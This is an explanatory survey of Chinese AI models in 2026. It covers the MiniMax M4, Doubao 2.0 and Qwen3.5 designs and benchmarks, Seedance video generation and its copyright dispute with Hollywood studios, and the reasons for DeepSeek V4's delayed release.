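M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, according to 有机大橘子 (2026) in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* ("After two days of testing, a few words on MiniMax M4"). It tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, behind eleven closed ones. But the reviewer found it slow and often waited ten minutes or more for a web page.

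MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said at a company event in Shanghai on December 6 that M4 was probably the best model in China, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) ("Yan Junjie appears at partner day and reveals the story behind M4"). He also said that only one department had worked on language models during M3's development, and that the whole company had since made them its single goal. Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that he still gave M4 only 50 points out of 100. He said the main constraint had been limited computing power.

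## Doubao 2.0 and Qwen3.5: the models from ByteDance and Alibaba

In February, ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 and Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Both companies are much larger than Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. ByteDance published very little about how it built Doubao 2.0, though it published a good deal about what customers use its models for. Alibaba published Qwen3.5's weights and most of its design.

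### The four versions of Doubao 2.0

Doubao 2.0 has three general-purpose versions (Pro, Lite and Mini) and a Code version for programming. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, Pro is for long reasoning and complex work, Lite balances quality and speed, and Mini is for handling large numbers of requests at once.

Doubao's audience is so large that a cheap version is valuable. On New Year's Eve, ByteDance's chatbot handled 1.9 billion requests. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives output prices of $2.37 per million tokens for Pro and $0.31 for Mini. If every request that evening had produced a 300-token reply, the replies would have cost about $1.35 million at Pro's price and $177,000 at Mini's. ByteDance doesn't pay its own list prices, but the gap probably reflects a difference in computing costs. Smaller models also tend to reply sooner, and ByteDance says response time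 is one of the main influences on user satisfaction.

Customers give up more quality with a smaller version on some tasks than on others. On OmniDocBench, which tests how accurately a model converts document pages into text, Mini's error score was 0.110, close to Pro's 0.099 and slightly better than the 0.115 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But on VideoReasonBench, where the model has to keep track of changes during a video, Mini scored 40.5 percent and Pro 77.8. A company could probably save money by using Mini to scan invoices, but it would need Pro to analyze complicated video.

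ByteDance put the Pro and Code versions in the Doubao app and offered all the versions through its cloud business, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). It is unclear which version answers an ordinary message in the app.

### What ByteDance's cloud customers do with its models

ByteDance based its priorities partly on how cloud customers in mainland China used its models. The largest share of requests involved processing unstructured information, such as reports, charts and customer comments. Education, content creation, and search and recommendation came next. Coding was one of the smaller categories.

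ByteDance concluded that businesses want a model to read a lot before it starts a multi-step task. It therefore worked on Doubao 2.0's ability to parse documents, tables and charts, and to find information in hour-long videos. ByteDance Seed also reported that a substantial fraction of users' queries include images, such as screenshots and scanned pages.

The usage data come from customers who joined an incentive program and agreed to share their records, and these customers may not be typical. The data also reflect what the earlier models could do. Manufacturing, carmaking and communications each accounted for less than 1 percent of traffic, and ByteDance suggested that its previous models may not have been good enough for those industries. Demand for other uses could therefore be larger than the figures indicate.

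### Results on images and video

ByteDance tested Doubao 2.0 on dozens of image and video benchmarks and also reported human scores for some of the video tests. The table shows six of the results, in percent.

| Test | Task | Doubao 2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro | Answering questions about charts | 71.2 | 69.0 | Not given |
| BabyVision | Basic visual perception | 60.6 | 49.7 | Not given |
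| VPCT | Visual puzzles about physics | 76.0 | 90.0 | Not given |
| VideoReasonBench | Tracking changes during a video | 77.8 | 59.5 | 73.8 |
| CrossVid | Combining information from several videos | 60.3 | 53.0 | 89.2 |
| TOMATO | Recognizing motion | 59.9 | 59.6 | 95.2 |

Doubao 2.0 beat Gemini on most of ByteDance's image and video tests, but some of its leads are too small to mean much, because Gemini's reported score on the same test can vary by almost four points. A later version of ByteDance's results page lists Gemini 3 Pro's TOMATO score as 55.8 instead of 59.6. On SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about pictures, ByteDance reported 71.4 for Doubao and 69.7 for Gemini, but Alibaba's own test of Gemini gave 73.2, which would have put Gemini ahead. Doubao's leads on BabyVision and VideoReasonBench are much larger and harder to attribute to such variation.

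ByteDance's model ranked third on February 16 on the Vision Arena, an outside leaderboard where people compare models' answers to questions about images.

Doubao 2.0 Pro was clearly weak on motion. On TOMATO, it scored 35 points below people and slightly below its predecessor, Seed1.8, which got 60.8. Part of the problem may be that ByteDance gave all the models two frames per second on the motion tests, so a quick wave of the hand might appear in only one frame. When ByteDance told Pro to write down the moving object's position in each frame before answering, its score rose to 65.3, still about 30 points below people.

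For long videos, ByteDance gave the model a tool called VideoCut, which lets it replay part of a video at a higher frame rate to check a detail. The table compares scores with and without the tool.

| Test | Average video length | Seed1.8 | Seed1.8 with VideoCut | Doubao 2.0 Pro | Doubao 2.0 Pro with VideoCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBench | 27 minutes | 62.4 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.8 |
| LVBench | 68 minutes | 73.0 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
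| ZeroVideo | 28 minutes | 6.9 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |

On all three tests, the old model with VideoCut beat the new model without it, so being able to look again at the right moment helped more than the other improvements in Doubao 2.0. Without VideoCut, Doubao 2.0 Pro was level with Gemini 3 Pro on CGBench (65.5) and ZeroVideo (14.3), the two tests for which ByteDance gave Gemini's scores.

### The Code version and what ByteDance kept secret

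ByteDance offers the Code version in TRAE, its AI code editor. The company says it prioritized reasoning about code and the quality of front-end code, which controls the parts of a website or app that users see, for products like TRAE.

These priorities match ByteDance's records of programming requests, in which front-end work was by far the most common kind and fixing bugs was the most common task. The programmers used Vue.js, a web-page toolkit popular in China, more than three times as often as its rival React. ByteDance doesn't name the product these records came from, but TRAE is a likely source. Owning both the editor and the model would let ByteDance see where the model fails and train the next version on similar problems.

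ByteDance's results tables cover only Pro, Lite and Mini, so it is hard to tell how much better Code is than Pro at programming. The company admitted that the Seed2.0 series had "considerable gaps with Claude" in coding.

ByteDance didn't release the weights for any version or disclose its parameter count, architecture or training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Pro's image scores come from a larger model, better data or a different design. They also can't tell why Mini is so much cheaper than Pro, or whether Mini's price covers the cost of running it.

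### How Qwen3.5 handles long texts

Much more is known about Qwen3.5. The model that Alibaba released on Lunar New Year's Eve has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 60 layers with 512 experts each. For every token, each layer uses ten experts chosen by the router and one that processes all tokens.

Fifteen of the 60 layers use full attention. The other 45 use Gated DeltaNet, the form of linear attention that Zhipu had tried and rejected for GLM-5. The layers repeat in groups of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer.

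A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a summary of the text so far, S, in the form of a table of numbers. Each new token produces a key k, which works like a label, a value v, which is the information to store under that label, and a query q, which is used to look things up. It also produces two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. The layer then takes four steps:

1. Fade the old summary: S ← α × S
2. Look up what the summary holds under the new key: old = S × k
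3. Correct that entry: S ← S + β × (v − old) × kᵀ
4. Read out an answer to the query: output = S × q

Suppose the summary holds 10 under some key, the new value is 5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The old entry shrinks to 9, and the correction then moves it halfway towards 5, to 7. If β were 1, the new value would replace the old one. In the model, keys and values are lists of 128 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

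Like any linear attention, this saves computation because the summary never grows, but details can get lost. A name mentioned once, 100,000 tokens ago, may have faded or become mixed with other entries. The full-attention layers are there to recover such details, since they can look up any earlier token directly.

The dimensions on the model card show how much memory this saves. A full-attention layer in Qwen3.5 stores 1,024 numbers for each token. For a text that fills the 262,144-token context window, 60 such layers would store about 16 billion numbers, or 32 gigabytes at two bytes each. Qwen3.5 has only 15, which need about 8 gigabytes. The summaries in the other 45 layers add roughly 0.1 gigabytes, however long the text is. A server can therefore keep about four times as many long conversations in the same memory. The number of comparisons between tokens also falls to a quarter.

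In its launch post, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5* (2026), Alibaba compared how many tokens per second its models can generate.

| Older model | Qwen3.5's advantage at 32,000 tokens | Qwen3.5's advantage at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (over 1 trillion parameters) | 8.6 times | 19.0 times |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.5 times | 7.2 times |

Qwen3-Max is far larger than Qwen3.5, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of attention. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a better comparison because it has 22 billion active parameters, only about 1.3 times as many as Qwen3.5. Most of the gain over that model must therefore come from something other than having fewer active parameters. The gain doubles as the text gets longer, as expected if attention takes less compute. But Qwen3.5 also drafts several tokens at a time, as GLM-5 does, and Alibaba doesn't report how much each change contributed.

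It is also unclear whether the linear layers make Qwen3.5 less accurate. Zhipu's test model lost 11 points on RULER at 128,000 tokens when half of its layers used Gated DeltaNet. But Zhipu had converted a finished model, while Alibaba used the mixture from the start of training. Qwen3.5 tied with the older Qwen3-Max-Thinking on one long-text test, at 68.7, and beat it on another by 63.2 to 60.6. Alibaba didn't publish results for a version of Qwen3.5 with full attention in every layer, which would have settled the question.

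### Training Qwen3.5 on text and images together

Like Moonshot, Alibaba mixed images and video into the main stage of training. The Qwen3 generation had a separate series for images, Qwen3-VL, but Qwen3.5 handles text, images and video in a single model. Alibaba said the training data included trillions of tokens of combined visual and text material, and that the model can analyze videos up to two hours long.

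Training on such a mixture can waste computing time, because the part of the model that processes images and the part that processes text need different amounts of computation. Alibaba divided the two parts among its chips differently and overlapped their calculations. It reports that mixed training ran at nearly 100 percent of the speed of text-only training, compared with Moonshot's 90 percent for Kimi K2.5. It also used 8-bit numbers for many calculations, which halved the memory needed for intermediate results and made training more than 10 percent faster.

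Qwen3.5 scored 88.6 percent on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, compared with 74.6 percent for the largest Qwen3-VL model. Alibaba credits early mixing for gains like this, but Qwen3.5 also has more parameters and more training data. Moonshot's experiment is better evidence that early mixing helps, because it held the amount of data constant.

Qwen3.5 and Doubao 2.0 Pro got remarkably similar scores on several tests that both companies used.

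| Test | Doubao 2.0 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| LVBench (long videos, without VideoCut) | 76.4 | 75.5 |

Each company tested its own model, so differences of this size don't show which model is better. Qwen3.5 did less well in an outside test by Roboflow, a computer-vision company. It passed 58.2 percent of the visual tasks and ranked 51st of 77 models on a list last updated in July 2026, by which time many newer models had come out.

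After this stage, Alibaba used reinforcement learning on what it called "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive." Like Zhipu, it used separate groups of chips to generate attempts and to update the model. It says this and other changes made the process three to five times as fast.

Alibaba also increased the number of languages and dialects the model supports from 119 to 201, and enlarged its vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 tokens. The larger vocabulary often lets the model represent a word with one token instead of several. Alibaba says this makes processing 10 to 60 percent more efficient in most languages.

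### Why Alibaba published its weights and ByteDance did not

Anyone can download Qwen3.5 and use it commercially under the Apache 2.0 license. Alibaba also sells access to a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, quoted by Willison, said it is the same model with a context window of 1 million tokens, web search and a tool for running code. People who download the weights can extend the window to about the same length, though according to the model card, the usual method may make the model worse on shorter texts.

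Alibaba said it wanted to let developers and businesses use AI for text, images and video without a matching increase in their computing budgets. That is a good reason to build an efficient model, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba gave the weights away when it could have charged a low price.

Alibaba probably released Qwen3.5's weights for free to attract customers to its cloud service. A developer who builds a product on the model may later pay for Alibaba's hosted version to avoid running such a large model themselves. Alibaba also had more to gain from outside developers than ByteDance did, because its own chatbot had far fewer users than Doubao.

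ByteDance doesn't appear to have explained why it didn't release Doubao 2.0's weights. The closest thing to a stated reason came in August, six months after the model came out, when DoNews' *字节Seed* ("ByteDance Seed"), a page of news summaries, reported that founder Zhang Yiming insisted on proprietary models developed entirely in-house. The report relied on unnamed sources. It also focused on Zhang's opposition to distillation, so his position may have had more to do with how ByteDance trained its models than with who should have the weights.

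ByteDance may not have wanted to give rivals the model behind China's most popular chatbot. It also sells cloud computing, so the cloud argument should apply to it too, but it may have judged that the app was worth more. ByteDance doesn't object to open weights in general, since it had already published a smaller language model with 36 billion parameters, described in NVIDIA's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct*, and allowed commercial use. Alibaba also keeps some models closed, so the two companies' policies differ less than their February releases suggest.

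### ByteDance's and Alibaba's later models

ByteDance upgraded Doubao 2.0 Lite at the end of April to process sound as well as text, images and video. The new Lite scored 72.5 percent on TOMATO, up from 57.3 in February and well above Pro's 59.9. But it got worse at some other tasks, falling from 64.2 to 59.4 on VideoReasonBench.

Seed2.1 followed on June 23 in two versions, Pro and Turbo. ByteDance put it in both Doubao and TRAE, according to Yang Liang (2026) in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* ("ByteDance's Doubao Seed2.1 officially released"). The company said it had used feedback from users and developers to guide the work and had focused more on performance in real tasks than on fixed benchmarks.

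In August, ByteDance released SeedRealtime, which can watch, listen and speak at the same time, according to *ByteDance's new "watch and listen" AI signals a broader Chinese push* (Hsiao, 2026). DoNews reported that month that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters.

Alibaba added smaller open versions of Qwen3.5, ranging from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, according to Qwen's GitHub page. The smallest can run on an ordinary home computer. On August 26 the company released Qwen3.8-Flash, an open-weight model with 125 billion parameters that cost about one-ninth as much to train as its predecessor, according to DoNews' *阿里千问* ("Alibaba Qwen").

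Alibaba said in September that the larger Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, had helped develop itself by designing experiments, creating training data and completing 33 rounds of improvement in just over a month without human involvement. A new version's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 40 to 45, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) ("Alibaba reports progress on multimodal models, with Qwen4 and next video model in training"). Alibaba also credited other training methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model's own work.

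Alibaba's flagship as of early December 2026 is Qwen4-Max, released on November 16. It has 2.4 trillion parameters (71 billion active), about six times as many as Qwen3.5. It uses a new sparse attention method and has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) ("Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max"). Yang Xiangfei (2026) reported in *阿里Qwen4正式发布 单任务平均费用大降6成* ("Alibaba officially releases Qwen4, average cost per task down 60 percent") that the average cost of a task fell by about 60 percent, partly because the model uses fewer tokens. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max through its apps and API, and said it would publish the weights of small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later.

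## Seedance 2.0: video generation and the copyright dispute

ByteDance officially launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 on February 12, 2026. People used it to make convincing clips of film stars and famous characters, and by February 20 several Hollywood studios and their trade group had sent ByteDance letters accusing it of copyright infringement. In August the trade group and ByteDance agreed on safeguards, but whether ByteDance had trained the model on films without permission remained unresolved.

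### How the model makes a video

ByteDance hasn't disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture, parameter count or training data, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The best guides to how it works are the company's reports on two earlier versions, though Seedance 2.0 may differ from them in important details. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) explains how the model generates pictures, and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes how ByteDance added sound.

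Raw video contains too many numbers for a model to process directly. A five-second clip of 864 by 480 pixels at 24 frames per second has about 150 million, because each pixel in each frame needs three numbers for its color. Seedance 1.0 therefore uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress video and then reconstruct it. The encoder replaces each block of 4 frames by 16 by 16 pixels with 48 numbers:

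compressed size ÷ original size = 48 ÷ (3 × 4 × 16 × 16) = 1/64

This shrinks the clip to about 2.4 million numbers. The rest of the system works on the compressed version, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels.

The model creates a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To teach it this, ByteDance mixes noise into compressed videos and trains the model to predict the difference between the noise and the original. The standard form of this method, flow matching, is:

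noisy video = (1 − t) × clean video + t × noise

velocity = noise − clean video

The value t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The model receives the noisy video, t and a written description, and predicts the velocity. When it generates a new video, it repeats this step:

next version = current version − step size × predicted velocity

Suppose one number in the noise is 10, the predicted velocity is 8 and the step size is 0.25. The number falls to 8 after one step and would reach 2 after four if the prediction stayed the same, but the model makes a new prediction at every step. Many different videos could fit the description at first, and fewer remain possible as shapes emerge from the noise.

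The network that makes these predictions is a transformer, like most language models, and it uses attention to compare parts of the video. Some layers compare positions within a single frame, while others compare positions across frames, which helps keep movement consistent. Dividing the work this way reduces computation. The compressed five-second clip has 31 frames with 1,620 positions each, so comparing every position with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons, while comparing them only within frames takes about 81 million.

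A language model that ByteDance built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B first expands the user's request into a detailed description like those in the training data. The main model then makes a 480p video, and a refiner model adds detail and raises the resolution to 720p or 1080p.

ByteDance also trained Seedance 1.0 on human preferences. People picked the best and worst of several videos, and ByteDance used their choices to train three models that scored videos on basic accuracy, motion and visual appeal. It then adjusted the video model to score higher, and used distillation to reduce the number of noise-removal steps. Seedance 1.0 could make a five-second 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip.

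Seedance 1.5 pro, from December 2025, generates sound and picture together. It has one branch for each and a joint module that passes information between them. This lets the model match a character's lips and voice as it generates both, instead of adding a soundtrack to a finished video. ByteDance says Seedance 2.0 has a "unified" architecture but doesn't explain how this differs from the two-branch design.

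### What users supply and what they get

Users of Seedance 2.0 can combine a written request with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) gives an example with four images: a storyboard, a character, a setting and some props. The written request specifies what each image is for. A video clip can supply a camera movement or a dance for the model to imitate, and an audio clip can supply a voice or a rhythm.

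The model produces 4 to 15 seconds of video at 480p or 720p, with stereo sound, according to ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). It can cut between several shots within one clip, extend an existing video, or change one part of a video, such as a character or an action. One outside provider charges $0.30 per second, or $4.50 for a 15-second clip, according to DeepLearning.AI. A faster version costs $0.24 per second.

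ByteDance acknowledges that the model sometimes deforms bodies and objects slightly, distorts sound, and fails to match lips to voices when several people speak. The model also has trouble keeping several characters consistent and reproducing text accurately.

### Comparisons with Kling, Sora and Veo

ByteDance compared Seedance 2.0 with Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1 on its own test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, using automated measurements and blind ratings by experts. The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for videos made from text alone.

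| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Following instructions about the picture | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Visual appeal | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Matching sound to picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Following instructions about the sound | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

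ByteDance chose the tasks, so some of them may suit its own model. For example, four of the 17 sound categories involve Chinese speech or opera. But Seedance also clearly led in English speech quality, scoring 4.17 against 3.17 for Kling, the best of the three rivals.

Kling 3.0 came closest to Seedance at preserving a supplied image while animating it, scoring 3.18 to Seedance's 3.31. Seedance had a larger lead on motion in the same task, 3.35 to 2.80. ChinaTalk also considered Seedance better, mainly because its characters stay more consistent and users can direct it more precisely.

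The most useful outside evidence comes from Arena, a website where people see videos from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. On April 8, 2026, Seedance 2.0 ranked first for videos made from text, with a preliminary score of 1450, ahead of Veo 3.1 at 1371 and Sora 2 Pro at 1364. Kling 3.0 wasn't in the top five. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 79-point lead means people would choose Seedance over Veo about 61 percent of the time, which is much less one-sided than the result of ByteDance's own test.

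Seedance also ranked first for animating images, but it led a model from xAI by only 29 points, which corresponds to winning about 54 percent of votes between the two.

### Whether Douyin's videos explain the quality

ChinaTalk argues that ByteDance's main advantage is the huge amount of video on Douyin, which has well over a billion users. Generating a video can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a chatbot's reply, which is a particular problem for Chinese companies under the US chip restrictions. Since video models tend to have similar architectures, ChinaTalk considers better data the most plausible reason these companies do so well.

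ChinaTalk also wrote that software engineers had credited Seedance's cinematic look to Douyin's videos. However, a reader pointed out in a comment that the person quoted in the original South China Morning Post story didn't work for ByteDance, so the quote isn't evidence of what the company did.

ByteDance says in its Seedance 1.0 report that it took the training videos from "diverse public and licensed repositories", which it does not name. Douyin could be one of them.

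The test results only partly support the theory. Kuaishou also owns a large short-video platform, and Kling 3.0 had the second-best motion score. But Google owns YouTube, and Veo 3.1 did much worse. ChinaTalk would answer that American companies face closer copyright scrutiny and so may be less free to train on such videos.

The theory also doesn't easily explain how quickly Seedance improved. ByteDance already owned Douyin when it built Seedance 1.5, which had the lowest motion score of the six models in the text-to-video test, at 2.39. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75 about two months later. ByteDance may have started using more of Douyin's videos or selecting them better, but access alone can't explain the improvement.

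### The voice from a photograph

Tech blogger Pan Tianhong also questioned Seedance 2.0's training data after uploading a photograph of his face. Although he hadn't provided a recording of his voice, the model produced a video in which he sounded roughly like himself. In another test, it generated what appeared to be parts of his company's office building that he hadn't shown it. ByteDance then suspended certain voice features, according to ChinaTalk.

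One explanation is that ByteDance trained the model on Pan's published videos. A model that learns sound and picture together could associate his face with his voice, and videos filmed at his office could have shown it the building. But the model may instead have just generated a typical voice for a man of his age and appearance, and a typical office, which Pan's demonstration can't rule out. A better test would compare the results for bloggers with those for people who have never published a video, and have listeners judge the likeness without knowing which voice is real.

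The demonstration was worrying whichever explanation is right. If a photograph is enough to produce a passable imitation of someone's voice, even people who have never shared a recording can be imitated.

### The dispute with Hollywood

The dispute began before the official launch. On February 11, filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt. Other users made scenes with superheroes and video-game characters, and some of the clips got millions of views, SpaceDaily reported.

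The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, was one of the first to object. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" and called on it to stop. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' faces and voices.

Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on February 13, a day after the launch. It accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney characters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that these included Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Paramount Skydance also sent a letter, followed by Warner Bros. and Netflix.

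On February 15, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against the unauthorized use of characters and celebrities' likenesses. The studios weren't satisfied, and on February 20 the MPA sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

The dispute may have delayed the international release, though ByteDance may have planned to start in China anyway. ByteDance's technical report describes the February launch as a release in China, and in April it still listed only the company's Chinese services as places to use the model. ByteDance later added Seedance 2.0 to the paid version of its video editor CapCut, which watermarks the model's videos and blocks uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters.

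Blocking uploads wouldn't have prevented Robinson's clip if, as his post suggests, he used only text. To stop videos like that, ByteDance also has to filter text prompts or check the finished videos.

On August 17, ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on copyright safeguards. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream, including their use in TikTok, CapCut and the video-making site Dreamina, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) noted that ByteDance had reportedly built the protections into new versions of both models the month before. The two sides said they would keep working together as the technology changes.

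The agreement seems to be about what the models produce. *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026) mentions no payment to the studios and no license to train on their films. As of early December 2026, no major studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance.

ByteDance faces a lawsuit over an earlier video model. In early October, US federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company must answer claims that it wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The plaintiffs include Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels. The ruling doesn't decide whether ByteDance broke the law. The case could matter for Seedance if it forces the company to reveal how it collects training videos.

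### Training, characters and likenesses

The complaints raise three separate legal questions, and ByteDance could win on one and lose on another.

Disney says ByteDance used Disney's works to develop Seedance without paying for them. Warner Bros. called the use of its material "a deliberate design choice", according to ArcaMax. The characters in the clips are good evidence that the training data contained pictures of them, but these could have come from trailers, fan videos or pirated films.

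ByteDance said it prioritized legally sourced videos for Seedance 1.0, but a video can be "public" in the sense that anyone can watch it without being free to copy. In a US court, the company could also argue that training is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The studios could reply that they already sell such permission. ChinaTalk noted that Disney reportedly made a $1 billion deal with OpenAI in 2025 that let Sora use its characters. It is also unclear which country's law applies, since ByteDance may have done the training outside the United States.

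The studios' case is probably strongest for videos that show protected characters, because a court can compare the video with the film and doesn't need to know how ByteDance trained the model. Disney says Seedance reproduces and distributes its characters and creates new works based on them. The MPA said the service launched without meaningful safeguards.

ByteDance could argue that users are responsible because they decide what to ask for. Disney has already countered this defense with its accusation about a "pre-packaged" library. If the model can draw Darth Vader without a picture from the user, then ByteDance supplied the character. ByteDance's promise of better safeguards shows that the company can do something to limit videos of copyrighted characters, though the promise isn't an admission that ByteDance broke the law.

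Copyright protects films and characters but not a person's face, so the studios can't claim copyright in Tom Cruise's appearance. Many US states give people the right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. SAG-AFTRA's complaint is mostly about the use of people's likenesses and voices without permission.

ByteDance requires anyone who uploads a real person's portrait as a reference to verify their identity or have legal permission, but the rule doesn't cover a user who types an actor's name. It also wouldn't have helped Pan, who uploaded his own photograph and got a voice he hadn't supplied. The August agreement may not settle such complaints either, because the MPA represents studios, not actors.

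### Seedance 2.5

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31, 2026. It doubles the maximum clip length to 30 seconds, and users can extend a clip several times to make a video lasting minutes. They can now supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). They can also edit a chosen stretch of a video without regenerating the rest, which makes mistakes easier to fix, particularly in longer clips.

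ByteDance gave 20 leading film studios and directors early access to a 4K version on October 22 and opened it to developers on November 16, according to a promotional column on DoNews. The column says that two recent Chinese television dramas used Seedance, one for a seal and the other for a mudslide, and that German director Tom Tykwer is using Seedance 2.5 to combine live actors with generated scenes.

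The next version, Seedance 3.0, may come out in late December. That date comes from a social media post by filmmaker Junie Lau, and ByteDance hasn't announced a schedule, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

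## DeepSeek V4: the expected release that came later

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, more than nine weeks after Lunar New Year. Early press reports correctly predicted that the model would handle very long texts, but they expected it sooner and overestimated how well it would program compared with US models.

### Why people expected V4 in February

Much of the expectation came from a January 9 article in The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of DeepSeek's plan to launch V4 in the coming weeks. CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026), a Reuters summary, gave the expected date as mid-February. Tests by DeepSeek employees reportedly suggested that V4 could beat Claude and GPT models at coding, and the model had reportedly made breakthroughs in handling extremely long coding prompts. Reuters couldn't immediately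 verify any of this.

Lyall noted in *DeepSeek readies V4 model as Chinese AI challenger targets coding supremacy* that V4's timing wasn't final but matched R1's release just before the previous year's holiday. That parallel probably made the rumor easier to believe.

An earlier rumor should have made people more careful. In June 2025, The Information described an upcoming DeepSeek model called R2 as highly anticipated, but DeepSeek's release list contains no model of that name.

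On April 3, The Information again predicted that V4 would be released within a few weeks, this time correctly. DeepSeek had missed an earlier date that others reported, but it doesn't appear to have announced one itself.

### The chatbot with a million-token window

In February, users noticed that when they asked DeepSeek's chatbot "who are you", its introduction now mentioned a context window of one million tokens. That was nearly eight times the 128,000 of V3.2, the company's current model at the time. As of February 18, the day after Lunar New Year, ChinaTalk had seen nothing official from DeepSeek.

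A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, since language models often get facts about themselves wrong. A better test would be to paste in a text much longer than 128,000 tokens and ask about details from the beginning. But V4 turned out to have a million-token window, so the users were probably talking to an early version of it, though they could have been using an older model that DeepSeek had adapted for longer texts.

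ChinaTalk found the new chatbot's style eerily similar to GPT-4's. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek that week of secretly training on its models' outputs, and ChinaTalk suggested the two were connected.

### Possible reasons for the delay

DeepSeek hasn't publicly explained the timing, but its release list suggests that V4 took unusually long. The company released V3.2 on December 1, 2025, and nothing else until V4, 144 days later. The longest earlier gap on the list, which goes back to July 2024, was 85 days.

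The best-known explanation for the delay is trouble with Chinese chips, which journalists have reported but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. In August 2025, The Information wrote that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei chips, after the government pressed Chinese companies to use local hardware. According to IEEE ComSoc, DeepSeek reportedly tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, found their performance inadequate, and turned to Nvidia's for at least part of the training. In December, The Information cited six people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China despite the US export ban.

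These reports may explain why V4 didn't come out in 2025. They don't explain as well why it missed February, because DeepSeek was apparently already using the Nvidia chips a month before The Information predicted a release within weeks.

The timing better fits the explanation that DeepSeek was preparing the finished model to run on Chinese chips. DeepSeek worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to optimize V4 for their latest hardware, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026). DeepSeek has published results from Huawei chips, which partly confirms the work with Huawei, but it is a guess that this work delayed the release.

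DeepSeek has also confirmed that training was unstable. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes sudden jumps in the model's error. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing component seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies. It capped the extreme values, and it chose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, so that the router and the rest of the model didn't change in step. The second remedy made training about 20 percent slower, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. The company says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works. Problems like these could easily delay a model by weeks, but DeepSeek doesn't link them to the release date, so this explanation is also a guess.

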